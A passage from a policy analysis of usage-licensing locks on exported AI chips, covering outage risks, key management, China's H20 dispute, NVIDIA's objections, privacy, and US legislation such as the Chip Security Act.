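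Imaging can show only that a chip matches its design, so the earlier reviewers must look for backdoors in the design itself. Each generation of chips would need new samples. Firmware changes more often, and outsiders should test every version before the manufacturer signs it, because a smuggler can keep using a flawed version long after lawful owners have replaced it.

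## Risks to lawful owners and the objection to kill switches

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so most chips with a usage limit would probably belong to lawful owners. The limit might make it easier for these owners to get permission to buy the chips, but it would not otherwise benefit them, and a failed renewal could stop their work.

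### Accidental shutdowns

The chips in a large training job work in step, so one stopped chip usually halts all the others. Suppose a job uses 10,000 chips and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance per day of a failed renewal. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one chip stops on a given day is

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Over a 30-day run, the chance rises to 95%. With 100,000 chips, it is 63% on any one day.

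These figures imply little added disruption, because training software regularly saves the state of the job and the operator can restart from the last save with a spare chip. Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 chips, which is equivalent to 5.4 a day on 10,000 chips. One failed renewal every ten days would add about 2% to that rate. The authorizer would also lose very little control by licensing spares kept in the same building.

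An outage at the authorizer is more serious because it affects every chip at once. If 10,000 chips running one job have weekly licenses that expire at evenly spaced times, one license expires about every minute. Without overlap between licenses, the job would stop about a minute after the authorizer went offline. The owner would do better to renew all the chips in a job together. A two-day outage would then stop the job only if it covered the renewal time, which has a 29% chance of happening. The authorizer could spread its own workload by giving each customer a different renewal day.

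Overlapping licenses reduce the risk further. If the owner can try again the next day, before the old license expires, and the two attempts fail independently, the job's daily risk falls from 9.5% to about one in a million. But a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first. If a tenth of failures have a lasting cause, such as a wrong registry entry, the daily risk falls only to about 1%, and someone has to fix the cause before the old license expires.

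A grace period lets the chip run for a while after its allowance reaches zero. The chip must record the use of its grace period in memory the owner can't reset, and must not offer another until it receives a valid license. Otherwise an owner with a two-day grace period could restart the chip every other day and never need a license. Ten minutes may be enough to save a running job, and would give a smuggler almost no extra computing time.

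Delivering licenses by satellite or courier in an emergency helps when the owner's connection fails, but not when the authorizer can't sign them. To prepare for a signing failure, the owner could keep a sealed reserve license for each chip. This works with numbered licenses but not with random nonces. A front company could abuse emergency requests by faking an outage and pressing the authorizer's staff for a quick signature. The authorizer could limit emergency licenses to a day or two, and to chips that recently passed an inspection.

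The table shows how much extra work each measure would give someone who diverted 10,000 H100s, at 40% of their dense 16-bit speed.

| Measure | What it protects against | Extra work for 10,000 diverted chips |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing three days early | Failed requests and outages of up to three days | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Two-day grace period | Outages of up to two days | 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Ten-minute grace period | Loss of unsaved work | 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
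| One sealed seven-day license per chip | Outages of up to a week, and some power failures | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The authorizer can also refuse a license by mistake, for example because a busy network made a location check fail. Owners need a way to appeal, but if chips kept running during a 30-day appeal, a front company with 10,000 of them could reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP before losing its case. In a dispute about location, an owner who still has the chips can prove it in an afternoon by having them answer an inspector's challenges. Disputes about what the chips are computing, or for whom, would take longer.

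### Deliberate shutdowns and lost keys

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* requires that nobody be able to use the security blocks to stop lawful use, leak data or manipulate a computation. Offline licensing gives some protection against sudden sabotage because a license can only add to a chip's allowance. Someone who steals the authorizer's private key can license any chip that trusts that key, but can't cancel an allowance already on a chip.

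Petrie's numbered licenses do let the thief cause lasting damage. He could sign a license with the highest possible ID and insert it into an owner's next batch. The chip would accept it and from then on reject every genuine license as out of date. Designers can prevent this by making the chip refuse any ID far above the last one it used.

A government that controls the authorizer can disable the chips by no longer signing licenses. If owners had monthly licenses and no spares, all of a country's locked chips would stop within a month. The threat alone might win a concession in a trade dispute. The delay before the licenses expire would give the buyer's government time to negotiate, but it wouldn't give owners another way to run the chips.

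The manufacturer could act faster if it signed firmware containing an immediate off command. The owner would have to install that firmware, but would have little choice if each license required the latest version, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for security fixes. They also suggest fallback rules that no update could remove, which would limit this power.

Destroying the keys could be worse than withholding licenses. *Embedded Off-Switches* warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the authorizer's private key, the chips would be permanently disabled. For 100,000 chips at $15,000 each, the loss would be $1.5 billion. The paper recommends encrypted backups in several places, hardware security modules and strict physical access controls.

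Backups protect against loss but create more opportunities for theft. Suppose each copy of a key has a 1% chance of being destroyed and a 1% chance of being stolen each year, all independent. With three complete, unencrypted copies, the chance of losing them all is one in a million, but the chance that a thief gets at least one is about 3%. With the two-of-three shares described earlier, the chance of losing the key and the chance of a thief getting it are each about 0.03%. Encrypting the backups lowers the risk from theft, but the authorizer then has to protect the decryption key as well.

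If the chip keeps the public key in firmware, the manufacturer can issue an update with a new key. If the key is wired into the circuit, as in *Embedded Off-Switches*, the designer would have to include a second public key from the start, and a separate body would hold the matching private key in reserve. Owners could then keep using their chips if the first private key were lost, but a thief who stole either private key could unlock the chips.

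### China's questions about the H20

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a less advanced chip that the company was preparing to sell in China again. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator mentioned calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's location and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. It asked the company for explanations and supporting material, according to China Daily (2025). NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. In a later statement quoted by Wccftech, NVIDIA said that no feature of its GPUs lets the company or a remote actor disable them.

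The public evidence supports the claim about location more than the claim about shutdown. NVIDIA has since released Fleet Intelligence, which can help show where a GPU is. But in April 2026 Ansari still rated hardware off-switches as needing research, and nobody appears to have published evidence of one in an NVIDIA chip.

Location reporting and usage licensing carry different risks for an owner. A location report can lead to an investigation, but the chip keeps working. NVIDIA says its monitoring software cannot change a GPU's configuration or operation. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track chips and report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) reports that NVIDIA opposed the act. Neither the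 software nor the act would disable a chip. A usage license is meant to disable chips, and it can do so even if nobody knows where they are.

Telemetry and kill switches are easy to confuse. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, writes that chipmakers can shut chips down through tracking systems, then explains that telemetry alone can't do this. Some other function has to act on the readings.

A foreign buyer can't easily confirm NVIDIA's denial, because much of the design is secret. If the design were open and auditable, outside experts could check that a locked chip has only the functions the seller has disclosed, and that a chip sold without a lock doesn't contain one. But openness wouldn't satisfy the Chinese government if the disclosed purpose of the lock were to disable chips in China.

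### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, denies that such functions exist and argues that they never should. It calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and says good security depends on several layers of protection, so that no single weakness can shut down a system. A usage limit adds a way for a working chip to fail, and the authorizer's signing system is a clear target. Thousands of security blocks don't solve this problem, since they all need licenses from the same source. Dividing the keys among several regulators makes theft and loss less likely, but the chips still depend on that group for licenses.

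NVIDIA compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The Clipper Chip encrypted communications but used a key escrow system so that the government could still read them. According to NVIDIA, researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the backdoor made users trust it less. The comparison is fair as a warning about centralized keys. But a license key can't decrypt anything on the chip, so a design that gives the authorizer no access to data or workloads addresses the objection about spying.

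Openness doesn't resolve the part of the objection about control. NVIDIA likens a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. If the dealer were open about it, the buyer would know about the remote control, and a contract could state when the dealer may use it, but the dealer would still have it. "Kill switch" is a reasonable name for a usage limit, even though the chip stops because a message fails to arrive.

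The company also points out that its GPUs are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. A limit that applied only to high-risk exports of data center chips would spare almost all of these machines. It could still affect a hospital in Malaysia that sends its scans to a local cloud company for analysis. The cloud company could keep some unlocked, less powerful chips for essential services.

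NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, because a lock would add costs and could reduce sales. Its distinction between hardware controls and optional software has also become less clear. In 2025 it defended software that customers install and control, but it now plans to make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for AI cloud companies outside the United States.

### Dependence on Washington

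Sharma, an economic analyst, warns that export terms could oblige a chipmaker to switch off chips that power an active defense system. He adds that there is no widely documented case of NVIDIA, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it had remotely disabled commercial chips over an export violation. This is only mildly reassuring, since today's AI chips don't have the full lock. Offline licensing would not shut chips down instantly, but a monthly license could expire before a war ends.

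A buyer could treat the risk as a reduction in the chip's expected life. If a permanent cutoff has a constant chance *h* per year and the chip would otherwise last *T* years, its expected working life is

(1 − e^(−*hT*)) ÷ *h*.

With a 2% annual risk of a cutoff, a five-year chip loses about 5% of its expected life, worth about $700 on a $15,000 chip. With a 10% risk, it loses 21%, or about $3,200. A rival supplier could charge that much more for an equally good chip without the lock. Governments would probably pay a larger premium, because a cutoff is most likely during a crisis, when they would need the chips most.

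China's response to the H20 suggests that suspicion alone can affect sales. Twelve days after the summons, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Beijing had sent companies notices discouraging use of the chip, especially for government or national security work. By August 2026, NVIDIA's revenue from Chinese data centers was near zero, according to The Standard. This is weak evidence about the effect of suspected kill switches, because American export controls and China's support for its own chipmakers would also have reduced sales.

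Buyers elsewhere may have to choose between a monitored chip and no chip. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, vice president of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia. He complained that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance, and that the new American rules risked "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval. His answer suggests that some buyers would accept conditions in return for access, especially if a lock replaced other checks instead of adding to them. A lock might still meet more resistance than a monitoring tool like Fleet Intelligence.

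Shared control would be the most direct way to address fears of an American cutoff. If any two of three governments could sign licenses, the United States could not shut down the chips on its own, but it also could not shut down a diverted chip if the other two kept signing. The exporter therefore has to give up some enforcement power if it wants buyers to trust that it won't abuse that power.

### What the authorizer learns

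The simplest form of licensing reveals very little. The authorizer needs a device ID or a nonce and a record of who may receive licenses, but not the customer's data, model or software. Regular reports of total usage would also reveal how busy the chips are. If a company's 10,000 chips went from 10% to 90% utilization, the authorizer could guess that the company had started a large project.

Maintenance monitoring already collects more than this. NVIDIA says its fleet software can track power use, utilization, memory bandwidth and the health of the connections between chips. It also says the software collects only machine telemetry and state data. Customers can inspect the source code and sample output, so they can check what leaves their servers, but not what NVIDIA or a government later does with it.

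License requests could also leak secrets hidden in their supposedly random nonces. The counter-based blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches* would make such leaks easier to detect, because the owner could predict every bit of the next request and withhold any file that differed.

Checking who uses the chips and why poses the largest privacy risk. To find a prohibited tenant, the authorizer may need a cloud company's customer records, which competitors and foreign governments would also like to see. Keeping workloads secret doesn't protect those records. The authorizer could ask for them only after a specific warning sign, or have an independent auditor examine them and report whether the company complies. With either approach, the authorizer would hold less sensitive information but would find some prohibited tenants later or miss them.

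### Which chips should have the lock

Sastry, Heim and colleagues would reserve remote enforcement for cases where the expected harm is very high. This is a stricter test than a high risk of diversion because it also depends on how much damage the chips could do. A dealer with 50 chips and a 20% chance of diverting them would divert 10 on average. A data center with 100,000 chips and a 1% chance would divert 1,000. The data center may therefore be a better candidate for remote enforcement, even though its owner is more trustworthy.

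The same test should apply to refusals. Strong evidence that thousands of chips have gone to a military laboratory could justify disabling them, but a late form or one failed location check could not. Limiting the lock to high-risk exports would protect other owners, but without published rules of this kind, owners of locked chips would still be exposed to arbitrary decisions.

Owners of other chips might still worry that the limit would be extended to them. CNAS would put its security module even on chips that need no license, so a later update might impose the requirement on those chips too. The manufacturer could prevent this by burning a fuse before sale that permanently exempts the chip, but the authorizer would then have no way to stop the chip from working if someone later smuggled it.

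## Putting the mechanism on chips and into law

A manufacturer could deliver the lock as a firmware update or design it into new silicon. Firmware would be ready sooner and could reach chips already in use, while new silicon could resist a much better equipped attacker. Petrie recommends doing both, starting with firmware. Both versions would use the same license format, so an authorizer set up for the firmware version could keep issuing licenses when the hardened chips arrived.

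### How long each route would take

In April 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months to develop and a more robust version would take six months. He thought that, in the best case, the lock could be on new and previously sold chips within a year. He called the development times rough because the chip architecture details needed for a more precise estimate are not public. The development times also assume that a chipmaker has decided to do the work.

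No chipmaker has announced such a decision. More than two and a half years later, no company appears to have shown firmware that stops an AI chip when its license expires, so the estimates remain untested. The closest comparison is NVIDIA's location software. According to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), NVIDIA had demonstrated it privately by December 2025 as an optional update that used the GPUs' confidential computing features. NVIDIA took almost another year to say that some overseas customers would have to use its tracking tool. Location software is easier to deploy than firmware that disables chips, because a failed location reading doesn't stop anyone's work. Six months to write the firmware may be about right, but a year to deploy it looks optimistic.

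CNAS's range of 18 months to four years for new silicon covers only the technical effort. Replacing most of the older chips might then take about four more years. If work began in January 2027, most chips in use would have the hardened lock between mid-2032 and early 2035. Their share of computing power would grow faster than their share of chips, because newer chips are more powerful. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, for example, chips sold in the last two years would supply at least three-quarters of it.

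| | Firmware | New silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 3 to 6 months (Petrie's estimate) | 18 months to 4 years (CNAS's estimate) |
| Spread | About a year from the start, at best | About 4 more years |
| Chips it can reach | New ones, and old ones whose owners update them | Only chips made with it |
| Main weakness | Flaws in secure boot, and physical attacks | Years of unlocked sales in the meantime |

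### Updating chips already sold

The factory can install the firmware lock on new chips, but updating chips already in data centers requires their owners' cooperation. Petrie suggests that governments require the update by law where they can. Elsewhere, BIS could make the update a condition of keeping "presumption of approval" status, under which BIS normally grants a buyer's requests for more chips. The manufacturer could also refuse warranty service on chips without the update.

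These inducements depend on what the owner still wants from the seller. By the earlier calculation, a 2% annual risk of a permanent cutoff lowers the value of a $15,000 chip by about $700, so locking 10,000 chips would cost a cloud company in Malaysia about $7 million. The company would probably accept that if it planned to buy the next generation of chips, but it might not if it never intended to buy again. A warranty also matters less as the chips age. No inducement would persuade a smuggler to lock his own chips.

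An owner might also claim to have updated chips that he has left alone. Suppose the license check first appears in firmware version 10. The authorizer could confirm the update this way:

1. The owner installs version 10 and raises the chip's minimum permitted version to 10.
2. The authorizer sends the chip a nonce.
3. The chip returns a report, signed with its private key, that contains the nonce, the version it is running and its minimum version.
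4. The authorizer checks the signature against the public key the manufacturer recorded for that chip, and issues the first licenses only if the minimum is at least 10.

The minimum version matters most, because the owner of a chip that reports version 10 with a minimum of 8 could still go back to version 8 or 9. Petrie wasn't sure whether current attestation reports include the minimum, but he hoped manufacturers could add it.

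Attestation covers only the chips for which the owner submits reports. If an owner updates 9,000 of their 10,000 chips and never mentions the rest, every report they send will be genuine. The authorizer would have to compare the reports with the manufacturer's sales records and ask about the missing 1,000.

According to the H100's product brief, which Petrie quotes, a device called the CEC handles secure boot by checking the firmware before it lets the GPU start. The CEC appears to be a separate controller on the board. If so, an attacker could try to replace it or interfere with its connection to the GPU, which is easier than altering the GPU's own circuits. A retrofit can't change this design, so updated H100s would probably be easier to unlock than new chips that check their firmware internally.

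### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress is closer to requiring location verification for chips than to requiring a mechanism that can disable them. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, sponsored versions of the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. inks bill to force geo-tracking tech* describes the early Senate version, which gave chipmakers six months to add location verification. It covered AI chips and servers classified under 3A090 and 4A090, as well as some high-end gaming cards.

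The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports a 42–0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Both articles describe bipartisan support for the bill.

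*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's version of the bill. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be a location signal or periodic inspections. Chipmakers and others covered by the rule would have to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when there were signs of tampering.

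The Act would produce some of the evidence an authorizer needs, but it wouldn't create an authorizer or a license that anyone could withhold. The first round of requirements probably couldn't include a usage limit, because the bill restricts that round to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, and nobody will have a working lock by then.

A later round of requirements might leave more room. Commerce would have two years to assess "enhanced" mechanisms and up to two more to require any it judged appropriate. If the Act became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and the enhanced ones by about December 2030, which would suit the development time for new silicon. But Commerce "may" impose the enhanced requirements, where the 2025 version had "shall". The provision also doesn't name usage licenses, so a lawyer would need to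 decide whether it could cover them.

Both rounds apply when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A data center that keeps its existing chips would have no new duty to update them, though it might if it sold them, even within the same country. Retrofitting those chips would require another law or one of Petrie's inducements.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, criticizes the bill for calling for "periodic" inspections, which an owner with missing chips could prepare for, and for making it optional to keep a central record of each chip's location and user. For any later lock, an authorizer would need unannounced inspections and that record.

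### Where the bill stands

By November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill contained the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The Trump administration had not endorsed them. The House had passed a version with no comparable measures, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep the Senate's measures, Kasanmascheff reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

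On December 4, 2026, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach all three measures to the final defense bill with minimal changes. The day before, Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, had given the last approval needed. The report relied on anonymous sources describing private negotiations. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the Act's chances look good, but its deadlines and definitions could still differ from the committee's version.

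### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the Act on March 3, 2026. SIA chief executive John Neuffer objected to "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushing them could damage trust in American chips. SIA had also joined other industry groups in asking Congress for a technical feasibility review before it legislated, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

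NVIDIA seems to have told different people different things about whether its chips can be located. Former congressional staff members say the company insisted in 2025 that this would take entirely new technology and would be easy to fool, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which relays reporting by Semafor. But Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA didn't respond to a request to confirm his account.

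Both stories are secondhand, and NVIDIA's own location software is better evidence than either. In May 2025 Reuters had already reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google tracked the locations of its own AI chips. This evidence makes it hard to call country-level tracking infeasible. It is fairer to call it untested, because nobody has published a test of these tools against an owner determined to fool them.

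SIA's words would apply much better to a usage limit than to location checks. Whatever NVIDIA's representatives told Foster was about the Chip Security Act. A company that can estimate where a chip is may still be years from being able to disable it securely.

Part of the industry supports the Act. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which six companies told congressional leaders they expected the Act to speed up export approvals and increase sales.

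### Foster's licensing proposal

Foster's initial plan, reported by Reuters on May 5, 2025, was for a bill that would give Commerce six months to write two sets of rules, one for tracking chips and one for preventing them from booting if they were not properly licensed under export controls. Foster acknowledged that preventing chips from booting would be technically harder, but thought it was time to discuss with chipmakers how they would do it. The Chip Security Act included tracking but not the boot requirement.

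In November 2026 he announced he would return to the idea with a stricter bill in 2027. According to Infobae, the bill would require a license to operate an advanced processor, and each chip would have to verify its license before it could connect. There is no published text yet.

Both plans would check a chip's permission before use. In the 2025 account, a chip would start only if it was properly licensed under existing export controls. The 2027 bill would instead create a license to operate the chip, which could expire or carry its own terms. That is closer to a usage license, although neither account mentions a meter, and Foster's earlier talk described time-limited licenses.

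The drafters will have to decide when the chip checks its license. If it checks only at startup, a smuggler can keep using it after the license expires by never switching it off. Petrie's running countdown avoids this. The word "connect" is also ambiguous. A chip that needs a license to join a network or cluster, but not to compute, would still be useful for any job that fits on one machine.

Foster's position in Congress will improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. He said that the scandal over NVIDIA's ties to Megaspeed had increased his colleagues' support for tracking chips. But disabling chips is a bigger step than tracking them, and by mid-November the administration had not endorsed even the tracking bill.

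The Chip Security Act took about 19 months to go from introduction to the reported deal on the defense bill. A licensing bill introduced in January 2027 that moved at the same pace would reach that point in August 2028. If Commerce then took a year to write rules, the requirement would begin in August 2029. A chipmaker that started work on Petrie's firmware when the bill was introduced could take a year longer than he estimates and still be ready. If chipmakers waited for Congress to agree before starting on new silicon, the first hardened chips would arrive between early 2030 and August 2032, based on CNAS's range.

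### Easier export terms for locked chips

The government could instead reward chipmakers for including the lock. When BIS asked for comments about on-chip governance in October 2023, it said that chips with features to limit the training of powerful models could become exempt from some controls. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) builds on this by recommending that Commerce publish a list of security features and exempt chips that have them from new restrictions. The exemption would give chipmakers a commercial reason to pay for the research.

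The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook proposed a higher limit on license-free imports for secure chips. Under an exception in the export rules of early 2025, a company in a partly restricted country could import up to 1,700 H100s a year, or the equivalent, without an export license. The Playbook would cut this to 200 in countries with a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, but keep the limit of 1,700 for chip models that BIS had certified as highly secure. At the Playbook's price of $25,000 per chip, certification would allow an extra $37.5 million in sales to each such customer every year. The extra revenue from three customers would exceed $100 million, the top of Petrie and Aarne's estimate of research costs for a simpler version of flexHEG, though revenue is not profit and some of those customers might have obtained licenses anyway.

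BIS would tighten the terms for ordinary chips instead of loosening them for locked ones. If someone later broke the lock, exports would be no freer than before the change. Chipmakers would have to prove that their mechanisms worked, which matters because BIS lacks the staff to test them. Certification would also require that the cost of removing the protection rise with the number of chips, much as Rohlf argues it should.

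A cap on each company's imports is only a modest obstacle to smugglers. To buy 10,000 unlocked chips in a year, they would need 50 front companies under the lower limit, rather than the six needed under the higher one. The Playbook says that a shell company costs as little as a few thousand dollars, so 50 might cost $150,000, while the chips would cost $250 million. Making 50 new companies look like plausible customers would be harder.

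The draft terms might also fail to produce a usage limit. They would accept location verification, a mechanism that makes a diverted chip less useful, or both, as long as the mechanism resisted tampering. A chipmaker would choose location verification because it is nearly ready and customers object to it less. If BIS wanted a usage limit as well, it would have to offer better terms for chips that had both. The Playbook would start accepting location checks after 60 days and performance limits after ten months, which is close to Petrie's timetable for firmware.

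Petrie thought NVIDIA might adopt the lock to sell chips to customers that the export controls exclude, possibly including some in China. That incentive has weakened. The Playbook would not offer easier terms for China or Russia, because a state might defeat the lock. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure headed for the defense bill, is meant to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Eastland reports. A lock could still give a chipmaker easier access to countries such as Malaysia, where the November 2026 rule added export license requirements.

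BIS might not have to wait for Congress. The Playbook says the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already lets BIS set conditions for export licenses, so it could offer locked chips faster approval or larger shipments. Chipmakers would bargain over the details. In January 2026, officials drafting terms for H200 sales to China wanted sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. NVIDIA pushed to raise the threshold to tens of thousands, according to Freedom Bunker. BIS said agencies routinely work with companies on such conditions.

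The chipmaker also has to believe that the offer will last. The Playbook proposed amending an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, but that rule no longer exists. A company that had started a four-year hardware project to qualify for the exception would have lost its reward before finishing. Congress could make the terms harder to withdraw by writing them into law. Otherwise, BIS would do better to offer them first for firmware, which a chipmaker might finish while the officials who made the offer were still in office.
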